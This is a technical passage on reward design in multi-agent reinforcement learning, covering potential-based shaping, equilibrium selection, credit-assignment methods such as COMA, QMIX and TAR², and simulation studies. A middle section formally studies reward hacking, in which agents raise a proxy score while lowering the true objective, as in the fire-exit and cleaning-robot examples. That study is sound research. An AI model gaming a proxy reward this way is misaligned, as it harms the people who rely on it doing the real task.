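Designers also add intermediate rewards to help agents learn, as with the bicycle that earned points for riding towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell's rule for safe additions starts by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be high for promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

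F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor used in the return. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If the task ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends, the last term approaches zero, provided the potentials are bounded. In both cases the total depends only on the starting state, so the additions change every policy's return by the same amount.

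For example, a designer who wants to draw a robot towards the door might set Φ = 2 at the door and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. A robot that starts elsewhere gets 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 on arrival. If it leaves at the next step, it gets 0 − 2 = −2, which discounting reduces to −1.8, cancelling the gain. If it stays forever, it loses 0.2 at every later step, and these discounted losses also add up to 1.8. The robot is rewarded when it reaches the door but gains nothing overall by going back and forth or standing there. Klassen's repaired bicycle reward, which gives 3 points for a step forward and takes 3 away for a step back, works the same way without discounting.

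Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents in *Theoretical considerations of potential-based reward shaping for multi-agent systems* (2011), proving that the additions leave the equilibria unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi give a different proof in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), with a separate potential Φᵢ for each agent. The designer can therefore reward a striker for approaching the goal and a goalkeeper for staying near the line without changing the equilibria of a shared reward for winning.

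Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, that any addition that is not potential-based changes an equilibrium in some task. Their construction has two routes between the same start and end, one direct and one with a detour. A potential-based addition adds the same total to both routes. Suppose another kind of addition gives the detour 4 points more, while the true reward gives the direct route 2 points more. An agent that maximises the combined reward then takes the detour.

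The guarantee applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones. If the designer rewards each robot for its own deliveries and then adds potential-based shaping, both robots still carry in equilibrium. The bonus for holding is not potential-based, so it could either repair the reward or ruin it.

The potentials cancel exactly only if the shaping and the learning algorithm use the same discount factor. In the door example, shaping without discounting would give the robot 2 points for arriving and take 2 away when it leaves. A robot that discounts by 0.9 counts the later loss as only 1.8, so it gains 0.2 from every brief visit and 2 points if it never leaves. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used a factor of 1.0 for shaping, while its learning algorithms used 0.95 in most experiments. In the results, this mismatch appeared to have little practical effect.

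Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach and how quickly. According to *SAT-MARL*, it may raise or lower performance, depending on the task and the potentials. Lu and colleagues repeat a suggestion by Ng, Harada and Russell to use the highest expected return from each state as that state's potential, but point out that a designer can't calculate this without a full model of the environment. In practice, designers approximate it by hand, which Urgun and Gungor consider a heavy burden in teams whose situation changes quickly.

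Potentials can also change during training, because each value is still added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses this to supplement the environment's reward with scores for agents' contributions, which change as the agents learn. Designers can phase out extra rewards that take other forms. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method that gradually reduces their weight to zero during training.

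### Several equilibria under one reward

Even with the shared reward, the two robots have to decide who holds the door. If each expects the other to hold it, both carry. In a third equilibrium, each robot carries with probability 3/4, and the team averages only 2.25 deliveries per round because the robots often make the same choice.

Individual rewards can determine which robot holds the door. If robot 1 gets a bonus of more than 1 for holding and robot 2 is rewarded only for its own deliveries, the only equilibrium has robot 1 at the door and robot 2 carrying. The shared reward cannot assign these roles because it is the same for both arrangements. But to design such individual rewards, the designer has to know beforehand that the team needs exactly one holder.

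The equilibria can also differ in value. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the "climbing game", in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward listed in the table for that pair of actions.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y | B chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
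| **A chooses Y** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A chooses Z** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The team does best when both agents choose X. At the start of training, each agent acts more or less at random, and against a random partner, X earns A about −6.3 on average, Y about −7.7 and Z about 3.7. Z is also the best choice for B, so the agents begin by choosing Z together, which earns 5. B then discovers that Y earns 6 while A stays with Z, and after B switches, A discovers that Y earns 7. They stop there, because an agent that tries X alone gets −30. If B chose only between X and Y, it would have to choose X about 77% of the time for X to become A's best action.

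Claus and Boutilier tested agents that ignored each other and agents that observed each other's actions and estimated what the partner would do next. The extra information made little difference. They proved that both kinds almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep trying every action but explore less and less over time, but they could not guarantee that it would be the best one. In another of their games, two matching pairs of actions earn 10, a safe pair earns 2, and mixing actions from the two better pairs brings a penalty. With a penalty of 100, the agents were almost certain to settle on the safe pair.

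More recent algorithms have the same difficulty. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents settled on a poor pair of actions in a version of the climbing game, even when the part of the algorithm that evaluates actions had information about both agents. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this pattern relative overgeneralisation, because an agent judges an action by how well it works with arbitrary partners rather than with a good one.

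One remedy is optimism, where an agent judges each action partly by the best result it could bring if the partner cooperated. Claus and Boutilier found that pure optimism did badly in the game with two equally good pairs of actions, because the agents could not agree on one. When each agent also considered how likely its partner was to match its choice, the agents reached one of the best pairs every time. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an algorithm found the best outcome of the climbing game with optimistic updates but not without them.

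Settling for 7 is a failure to learn, since the reward is correctly highest for the best outcome. Difference rewards would not prevent it, because they preserve every gap in reward between an agent's actions. At the start of training, X would still look about 10 points worse than Z to agent A.

### When the shared reward is wrong

So far the team's deliveries have been the true objective. Suppose instead that the door is a fire exit, and that each robot standing in it does harm worth two deliveries. The designer has forgotten this and still rewards only deliveries. Under the true objective, two carriers are now worth 2, one carrier and one holder are worth 3 − 2 = 1, and two holders are worth −4.

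With the shared reward, the robots still learn that one of them should hold the door, and they achieve 1. Robots rewarded only for their own deliveries both carry and achieve 2, the best possible result, because two errors happen to cancel. The example shows that agreement with the team reward is useful only to the extent that the team reward is correct. Difference rewards and potential-based shaping would keep the designer's mistake, because both preserve the equilibria of the team reward as written.

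Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a mistaken reward is harmless. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected return. An agent that switched from π′ to π would then do better on the proxy and worse on the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, improving the proxy can never lower the true return.

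Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the designer leaves the kitchen out of the proxy reward, the proxy is still safe, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The robot might miss the kitchen, but no choice that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner gets one point less. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

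Safety becomes much rarer once policies can involve chance. Under the earlier proxy that leaves out only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time, and nothing else, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the first robot is better under the proxy but worse under the true reward. The same reversal occurs when three robots each look after one room and share the proxy reward, so dividing the work does not remove it.

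Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If an agent can choose among all stochastic policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases where one of the rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward does exist, except for some very simple lists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this exception as a correction.

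The theorem covers a single decision-maker, so it applies directly to a team directed by one controller. Agents that choose independently can produce only some of the joint policies that a single controller can, and the proof does not automatically extend to them. The cleaning-robot example shows that independent agents can still have a hackable reward.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only reversal involves policies that no training run would find, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out formally. This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one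 in use before training. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which reference is chosen. In the fire-exit example, training on deliveries lowers the true result from 2 to 1 if both robots used to carry, but raises it from −4 to 1 if both used to stand in the doorway.

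## Theory: what a shared reward costs in learning

Even if a shared reward describes the goal perfectly, agents may learn slowly from it, because it mixes the effects of each agent's actions with the effects of everyone else's. This slowdown is easiest to calculate when the agents don't influence one another, as in a warehouse where each robot works in its own aisle and the team reward is the total number of parcels they deliver.

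### How many trials an agent needs

Suppose one robot compares a new route with its old one, and it delivers exactly one more parcel per round on the new route. Its n − 1 teammates are trying out routes too, so their deliveries vary independently from round to round, each with a variance of 1. The teammates therefore add a variance of n − 1 to the team reward, whichever route this robot takes.

If the robot tries each route m times and compares the average team rewards, the difference has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2(n − 1)/m). For a reasonably reliable comparison, the real difference of 1 should be at least two standard errors:

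1 ≥ 2√(2(n − 1)/m), so m ≥ 8(n − 1).

The robot needs 80 trials of each route in a team of 11 and 800 in a team of 101. If it saw only its own deliveries, one trial of each would be enough. All the robots can make their comparisons in the same rounds, so the team of 101 needs about 1,600 rounds in total, not 1,600 per robot.

*TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025), a paper on dividing up team rewards, finds a similar pattern in algorithms that adjust policies directly, where the variance of each agent's updates grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In the warehouse, a difference reward would remove the noise by counting only the robot's own parcels.

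The robots could also take turns. If the others keep to their usual routes and always deliver the same number, a robot can test its new route in a single round. But 101 robots need 101 such rounds, so the number of rounds still grows with the team. A cleverer plan might change several robots' routes at once and work out afterwards which changes helped.

### A limit for every algorithm

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how well any such plan can do. In their task, n agents each choose between two actions, once per trial. One of the actions is worth 1 and the other 0, and the team reward is the average over all agents. For any algorithm that learns only from this average, there is some assignment of right and wrong actions for which it needs at least

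m ≥ (0.32n − ln 4) / ln(n + 1)

trials to come within 0.05 of the best possible average.

The proof starts from the fact that the average reward can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different sequences of rewards. An algorithm that makes no random choices can therefore end with at most that many policies. If the right actions are drawn at random, any one policy has at most an e^(−0.32n) chance of being nearly optimal. With too few trials, the algorithm can produce too few policies to cover all the tasks it might face. Bagnell and Ng then extend the argument to algorithms that make random choices.

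The limit holds even for a central learner that picks every agent's action and knows that the reward is an average of separate contributions. But the formula gives smaller numbers than one might expect from "roughly linear in the number of agents". By the formula, 101 agents need only 7 trials, far fewer than the 1,600 rounds in the warehouse, where each robot learned alone with noise from its teammates. As an example, Bagnell and Ng say that 100,000 traffic signals may need on the order of 100,000 days of experience, but the formula gives about 2,800 days.

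It is also a worst case, because knowing one agent's right action doesn't help find another's. If the same action were right for every agent, two trials would be enough to find it. The task also has only one state, so the agents' observations carry no information about who contributed what, whereas in a real warehouse they often would.

Bagnell and Ng show that if the learner sees each agent's reward separately, the number of trials need grow only with log n. Each trial provides data about every agent. A larger team mainly raises the chance that some agent's estimates are badly wrong, but that chance falls exponentially with more trials, so a few extra trials make up for many extra agents. The proof assumes that each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours, that the learner knows who they are, and that exploration covers every local situation often enough.

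In this proof, the learner uses the separate rewards only as measurements. It uses them to estimate a model of the task, then searches for the joint policy with the highest team average, which may take a lot of computation. No agent pursues its own reward, so the result does not show that individual rewards would lead to good teamwork.

Bagnell and Ng let agents pursue local rewards in an experiment with a ring of computers, where a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. Agents that learned from their neighbourhood's reward needed about the same number of examples at every size tested, up to more than 100 agents. With the shared reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly linearly with the number of agents. However, the local learners were not guaranteed to reach the best joint policy.

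### Filtering out the teammates

An agent that receives only the team reward can try to estimate its own part of it. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, model the team reward at time t as

gₜ = r(i) + bₜ,

where r(i) is the agent's own contribution in state i, and bₜ is everything that comes from elsewhere. They assume that r(i) stays fixed while bₜ drifts by small random steps. If the team reward jumps from 12 to 20 just as the agent moves to a new square, most of the jump probably comes from the square. If it has risen by 8 when the agent returns to the same square much later, the teammates are the likely cause. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from a stream of measurements, updates both estimates at every step, and the agent learns from its estimate of r(i).

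Chang and colleagues tested the filter with ten agents in separate copies of a small grid world. One square was worth 20 points, another 10, and every agent received the sum of all ten agents' rewards. Seven of the filtering agents found the best policy, and three settled on a slightly worse one. Without the filter, about half of the agents found the best policy early. When the others caught up, the total rose whatever the early learners did, so the early learners "unlearned" their good behaviour and their performance collapsed.

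The filter needs no simulator or information about the teammates, but it depends on the assumption that an agent's contribution is fixed. That assumption fails for the two robots at the heavy door, because each one's better action depends on what the other does. The filter therefore gives no general guarantee that the agents will find the team's optimum.

### COMA

Foerster and colleagues' COMA uses a critic, a neural network that estimates the team's expected return from each joint action. The critic takes as input all the agents' actions and, where possible, the full state of the world. It is needed only in training, and afterwards each agent follows its own policy, using what it can observe.

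To calculate an agent's credit, COMA keeps the teammates' actions as they were and asks the critic for the value of each action the agent could have taken. It averages these values, weighted by the probabilities in the agent's current policy, and subtracts the average from the value of the action the agent did take:

Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σₓ πᵢ(x | hᵢ) Q(s, (x, **a**₋ᵢ)).

Here, Q is the critic's estimate, x runs over the agent's possible actions, and πᵢ(x | hᵢ) is the probability of x given the agent's history hᵢ. Training makes actions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

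For example, suppose a robot at the heavy door carries half the time and holds the door half the time, while the other robot carries. The team delivers 2 parcels if the first robot carries and 3 if it holds the door, so the average is 2.5. Carrying gets a credit of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and holding gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. In the warehouse with separate aisles, the teammates' deliveries are included in both the team's total and the average, so they cancel.

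Amato describes this as a difference reward computed from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. Foerster and colleagues list two practical advantages. COMA does not have to simulate what would have happened without the agent, and the designer does not have to choose a default action to replace the real one.

The subtracted average, b, does not bias learning, because it is the same whichever action the agent takes. Its expected effect on the update is

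Σₓ πᵢ(x) ∇log πᵢ(x) · b = b ∇Σₓ πᵢ(x) = b ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. COMA therefore keeps the team's objective. With a suitable critic, Foerster and colleagues prove that it converges to a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change improves. In the climbing game, that could be the outcome worth 7 instead of the one worth 11. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2000), Peshkin and colleagues had accepted the same limit for agents that receive identical payoffs and each improve their own policy.

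The critic must learn from the team reward, so COMA is still subject to Bagnell and Ng's worst case. Some noise also remains because, as *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the credit still depends on what the teammates happened to do in that trial. At the door, carrying gets a credit of −0.5 when the other robot carries and 1.5 when it holds, so the credit for carrying keeps changing sign if the other robot is exploring. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) note in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a full central critic becomes impractical to train with more than a handful of agents.

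### VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition avoids a single large critic by building the team's value from one smaller function per agent. In Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN), the team's value is a plain sum:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

After each step, the algorithm compares this sum with the team reward plus the discounted value it expects from the next step. It then adjusts all the Qᵢ together to reduce the difference. The algorithm isn't given each agent's share of the reward, so it infers the shares over many trials from how the total changes when agents act differently. After training, each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ. Since a sum is largest when every term is as large as possible, these separate choices also maximise Q_tot.

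A sum can't represent every team reward. Suppose a crate is worth 4 points if both robots lift it and nothing otherwise. In any sum, the values for "both lift" and "neither lifts" must have the same total as the two values for one robot lifting alone. Here, the totals are 4 and 0. If the robots try all four combinations equally often, the closest sum gives 3 for lifting together, 1 for each robot lifting alone and −1 for neither. Robots already at the crate would still lift it. But if they first had to choose between the crate and another job worth 3.5, they would take the other job.

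Rashid and colleagues' method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a neural network that has no negative weights. Q_tot can then be nonlinear, and even flat in places, but it never falls when one agent's Qᵢ rises. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that this is enough for the agents' separate choices to maximise Q_tot. QMIX can represent the crate task exactly, for example by giving each robot a value of 1 for lifting and 0 for not lifting, with Q_tot = 4 · max(0, Q₁ + Q₂ − 1). A second network sets the weights according to the state of the world, which is needed only during training.

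QMIX fails in the door example because it cannot exactly represent a task where an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment, according to *QMIX* (2018), which introduced the method. If a robot's Qᵢ is higher for carrying than for holding, Q_tot can't be higher for holding, whatever the other robot does. The table shows the closest values that each method can reach if the robots try all four combinations of actions equally often.

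| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | True team reward | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest fit with QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries | Carries | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Carries | Holds | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Holds | Carries | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Holds | Holds | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under both fits, each robot's own values are higher for carrying, so both carry and the team delivers 2 parcels instead of 3. The robots might still recover as they explore less, because a robot whose partner nearly always carries will see that holding raises the total. They would also do better if they moved in turn, because QMIX allows a robot to base its choice on seeing its partner already at the door.

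Larger losses are possible. *QR-MIX* (2020) describes a two-agent game with three actions per agent, in which the team earns 12 if both agents choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. VDN and QMIX fail to learn the best pair of actions.

Later methods relax the restriction. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) describes WQMIX, which gives more weight to promising joint actions when fitting the values, and QTRAN, which replaces QMIX's restriction with a set of linear conditions. Rashid and colleagues note that QTRAN can represent many more tasks than QMIX, but that meeting its conditions exactly takes too much computation to be practical. The approximate version performed poorly on complex tasks.

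Value decomposition can use separate reward measurements when they exist. In Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz's *Locality Matters* (2022), the designer divides the agents into groups, and the algorithm learns each group's value from that group's own reward. The agents still maximise the sum over all groups. For a simplified problem with n agents and K actions each, the paper proves an upper limit on the total reward lost during learning. This limit grows with √(nK) if each agent's reward is visible, compared with √(Kⁿ) for a standard method that ignores this structure. With ten agents and two actions each, the numbers under the root are 20 and 1,024. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of separate rewards, because the standard method also treats every joint action as a separate case. If only a team reward is available, the paper's method can learn to split it, as long as the reward is roughly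 a sum of local contributions.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a way to divide a team's result fairly among its agents. Each agent's share is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

Suppose one robot carries parcels while the other holds the heavy door, and together they deliver 3. As before, a lone carrier delivers 1 and a lone holder none. If the carrier joins first, it adds 1 and the holder then adds 2. If the holder joins first, it adds nothing and the carrier then adds 3. Averaged over the two orders, the carrier adds 2 and the holder adds 1, which sum to the team's 3 deliveries.

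A fair division can still be a poor reward. If one robot carries, the other's Shapley value is 1 whether it carries or holds, although the team does better if it holds. If a lone carrier delivered 1.2 parcels per round on average instead of 1, the other robot would get 1 for carrying and only 0.9 for holding. Both robots would then carry, as they did when the designer rewarded each for its own deliveries.

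Computing Shapley values also requires estimating what every subset of the team would achieve, using a simulator or a learned model. Ten agents form 1,024 subsets, including the empty one, and each extra agent doubles the number. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note that exact calculation is infeasible for large teams and that approximations can miss subtle interactions. Their method estimates the agents' contributions from a random sample of subsets.

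### TAR²

That method, TAR², is for tasks where the team receives one reward at the end, such as the result of a soccer match. A neural network first divides the reward among the time steps and then divides each step's portion among the agents. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so agent i's reward at step t is

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent's weight) × (step's weight) × (team's final reward).

If a match is worth 10 points, a step has a weight of 0.3 and the passing player's share of that step is half, the pass earns 1.5 points. The network learns from recorded matches by adjusting its predicted portions until they add up to the team's actual reward. It also receives the outcome of each match, which helps it connect early actions with the result. In an earlier version of the paper, *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy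 and colleagues (2024) show that the agents can then use ordinary single-agent algorithms.

Kapoor and colleagues (2025) also claim that TAR² is a form of potential-based shaping and so always preserves the optimal policy. Their proof does not establish this, because a potential may depend only on the current state, and theirs includes the reward for the whole match, which depends on what happens later. The total that TAR² adds can therefore change with the agent's behaviour, which potential-based shaping rules out.

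The door is again a counterexample. The network could assign each robot exactly the parcels it carries, and the weights would still add up to 1. Robots that learned from these shares alone would both carry. The proof adds the shares to the team reward, but that does not fix the problem. When its partner carries, a robot that switches from carrying to holding gains 1 from the team reward and loses 1 from its own share, so it has no reason to prefer holding.

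Agents trained with TAR² received more reward than agents trained with four other redistribution methods in three simulated soccer tasks and three combat tasks. This is good evidence that TAR²'s division of the reward helped learning in those tasks, but it doesn't show that the division preserves the optimum in general.

### What the designer still has to specify

All of these methods can start from a single team reward. As with the difference reward, the designer does not have to write a separate reward for each agent, but any mistake in the team reward remains.

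The designer also has new decisions to make, such as what the critic sees, how the values combine or which agents belong to the same group. Mistakes here are easier to detect than mistakes in the reward. If QMIX leads both robots to carry, the team reward is lower than it could be, and the designer can see this by comparing it with another algorithm's result. But if the team reward omits the harm of blocking a fire exit, a better algorithm can raise the score while making the real outcome worse.

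Bagnell and Ng's findings are a strong reason to record each agent's results where they are easy to measure, as with deliveries per vehicle. The designer can use these measurements to speed up learning and still have the agents maximise the team's total.

### Lazy agents and free-riders

A shared reward can also produce a lazy agent, which learns to do little because its teammates already earn the reward. Sunehag and colleagues designed VDN partly to prevent this. Suppose one robot has learned to deliver 10 parcels per round while its partner stands still. When the partner starts to practise, it gets in the way, and deliveries fall to 9. This lowers the shared reward, so the partner may learn to stay still, even though the two could deliver 13 with more practice.

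This resembles free-riding in economics, but the cause is different. Suppose five workers divide their output equally. Extra effort by one of them adds 10 to the output but causes that worker fatigue equivalent to losing 4. The worker receives only 2 of the 10 and is better off not making the effort, although the group would gain 6. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed that if no one can observe individual effort, no rule for dividing the whole output among the workers gives all of them a reason to work as hard as they should.

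For artificial agents with a shared reward, by contrast, effort doesn't lower their reward unless the designer subtracts a penalty for it. The designer also doesn't have to divide a fixed output, and can give each of the five agents the full 10 points. Even if each received only 2 points, working would still earn more than idling.

A designer can recreate the workers' problem by giving each robot a fifth of the team's result and deducting the energy it uses. If working adds 10 to the team's result and uses energy worth 4, the robot gets 2 for working but loses 4, so it does best to stay idle. The lazy robot in the warehouse would get more reward by working once it had learned how, so a better learning algorithm could get it to work without any change to the reward. But the robot whose reward deducts energy would stay idle until the designer changed the formula.

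## Experiments that compare shared and individual rewards in simulated teams

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer gave three different rewards to otherwise identical simulated learners. Both kinds of failure, a wrong reward and slow learning, appeared in the simulation.

### The bar problem

The simulation adapts the El Farol bar problem. Each week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go to the bar. A night with x visitors is worth α·x·e^(−x/6) to the team, where α sets how much that night matters. This value peaks at six visitors because a nearly empty bar is dull and a full one is unpleasant. In one version, all seven nights had α = 1. In the other, one night had α = 7 and the rest had α = 0.

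Wolpert and Tumer compared these rewards:

- The divided reward splits each night's value equally among the agents who came that night.
- The shared reward gives every agent the total for the week.
- The difference reward gives each agent the week's total minus what it would have been if that agent had stayed at home.

Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward it would get from each night, favoured nights with high estimates, and explored less over time. The learning settings were the same for all three rewards, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

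The divided reward fails because it gives agents a reason to attend a crowded night even when doing so lowers the total. When only one night counts, six visitors make it worth 15.45, or 2.58 each. A seventh visitor lowers the total to 15.26 but still comes, because it would get 2.18 that night and nothing on any other. The same is true of every later visitor, since even a small share is more than nothing. If all 168 agents came, the night would be worth practically zero. Under the difference reward, the seventh visitor would get 15.26 − 15.45 = −0.19, so it would do better on another night.

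With seven equal nights, an agent with the divided reward does best on the emptiest one. Agents that followed this incentive would spread out evenly, 24 to a night, for a weekly total of about 3.1. The best arrangement is much less fair, with six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2. Agents with the divided reward would have no reason to stay on the crowded night.

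In the simulation, the divided reward led to very poor totals that fell further as the agents learned. The shared reward led to the best possible total in both versions, but only after 1,250 weeks when one night counted and 6,500 weeks when all seven did. With the difference reward, the agents reached it about five times faster in the one-night version and more than 30 times faster in the seven-night version. When Wolpert and Tumer varied the number of agents in the one-night version and looked at the results after 2,000 weeks, the shared reward worked well for small teams and less well for larger ones, while the divided reward did badly at every size.

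The divided rewards always add up to the team's total, so the agents' average reward fell when the total did. From the learning curves alone, a researcher could have mistaken this for a failure to learn. The formula rules out that explanation, because each agent that joined the crowd raised its own reward and reduced the others' combined reward by more than it gained.

The experiment measured success by the shared reward, so it could not have found a fault in that reward. Wolpert and Tumer also call their learning algorithm extremely primitive, so the numbers of weeks are weak evidence about modern methods.

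### A difference reward with a mistake in it

Wolpert and Tumer built another task to test what happens when the designer of a difference reward is wrong about what an agent influences. In this task, each leader has two followers who automatically go to the bar on the same night as the leader.

Suppose there are two nights, 0 and 1, and a group earns 1 point if all three members go on night 1 and nothing if they all go on night 0, so the leader should choose night 1. To calculate the leader's difference reward, the designer moves the leader to night 0 in the record but forgets that the followers would have moved too. The formula then uses the group's score for a leader on night 0 with followers on night 1, a combination that can never happen. If that score is 2, the leader gets 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0.

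Wolpert and Tumer chose the values so that this mistake would lead to the worst possible total. When they guessed at random which agents each leader influenced, the team started badly and then got worse. After 500 weeks, a program searched the attendance records for the two agents whose choices most closely matched each agent's own, and treated those two as under that agent's influence. The team's total rose almost at once to the optimum. The team reward had been correct throughout, and the error was in how individual rewards were derived from it.

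### Soccer and foraging robots

In *Learning Roles*, Balch (1997) studied whether the choice of reward affects how robots divide up work. He trained teams of four simulated soccer robots against a fixed, hand-programmed opponent. Each robot could move to the ball, get behind it or drop back to defend. It chose among these three skills knowing only whether it was already behind the ball, which allows nine possible policies. With the shared reward, every robot got 1 point when the team scored and lost 1 when the opponent did. With the individual reward, only the robot closest to the ball at that moment gained or lost the point.

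Balch trained ten teams with each reward, for 100 games per team. Including games from early in training, teams with the shared reward won by an average of 6 points to 4, and teams with the individual reward lost by an average of 4 to 6. All ten teams with the individual reward ended up as four identical forwards. Their opponent differed only in having a goalie in place of the fourth forward. Every team with the shared reward developed one forward, at least one goalie and at least one "mid-back" that always tried to get behind the ball.

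After 100 games, the robots with the individual reward had almost stopped changing their policies, averaging 0.05 changes per game compared with 0.25 under the shared reward, so slow learning does not explain their defeats. Balch's explanation is that a goalie with the individual reward would lose a point whenever the opponent scored and never gain one. However, he tried only one individual reward, and a designer could have added a point for each save. The comparison also favored the shared reward, because its total over a game equals the goal difference, which Balch used to measure success.

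In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch found the opposite. Teams of one to eight simulated robots collected red and blue objects and took each one to the bin of its colour. With the individual reward, a robot was rewarded only for its own deliveries. With the shared reward, it was rewarded for a delivery by any robot on the team. A third reward was also individual but added points for intermediate steps, such as picking up an object or carrying it towards a bin.

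Teams with either individual reward collected about as many objects as Balch's best hand-programmed strategy. Teams with the shared reward collected fewer. They were again the most varied, but in this task the more varied teams did worse. The extra points made learning faster without improving the final result. Balch also used the plain individual reward to train policies for one and two real robots, which collected far more after training than before. He did not try the shared reward on them.

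One robot's delivery takes little away from another's, so both rewards match the foraging goal well. They differ in what a robot can learn from them. Under the shared reward, a robot wandering with an empty gripper gets credit each time a teammate delivers something. More training time might not have solved this, because the policies had largely stopped changing under all three rewards, and the teams with the shared reward had settled on worse policies.

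Balch was not certain why the two tasks gave opposite results. He suggested that teams are more likely to benefit from diversity when a task needs several agents, as soccer does, whereas one robot can forage alone. *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* gives this some support. In its case study, pairs of agents had to work together without communicating, and learning methods that let teammates specialise generally did at least as well as methods that forced them to be alike.

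A task can need several agents without rewarding them for behaving differently. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) classifies team rewards by whether agents have to behave differently to maximise them. Suppose two robots each have one hour to spend in two rooms, and the team's score is the sum of the rooms' scores. If a room's score is the longest time that either robot spends there, specialists that take one room each score 2, and robots that divide their time identically score only 1. If the work takes two robots at once, so that a room's score is the shorter of their two times, the identical robots still score 1 and the specialists score 0. Soccer needs several players, but it rewards specialists because someone has to defend while someone else attacks.

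A smaller study shows that the teammates' behaviour matters. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) placed three simple learning agents in nine-cell worlds to collect positive and negative rewards. Agents in the same cell split the rewards there. The agents either kept their own rewards or all received the team's average. When the group also included an agent that moved at random, average rewards gave worse results than individual ones. Without the random agent, and with 100,000 steps to learn, average rewards gave slightly better results overall.

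Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute the first result to the difficulty of judging an action when other agents' movements affect the reward. They suggest the second occurs because agents with a common reward gain by going to different cells instead of splitting one. Scores were low in every condition, so the study is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

### Lazy agents in the VDN experiments

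These early studies used simple learners that stored an estimate for each situation. In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues used neural networks to test their value-decomposition networks (VDN), which infer each agent's share of the team's value. They placed pairs of agents in small grid worlds and gave both agents the same team reward. They compared VDN with a central learner that chose both agents' actions and with agents that learned independently.

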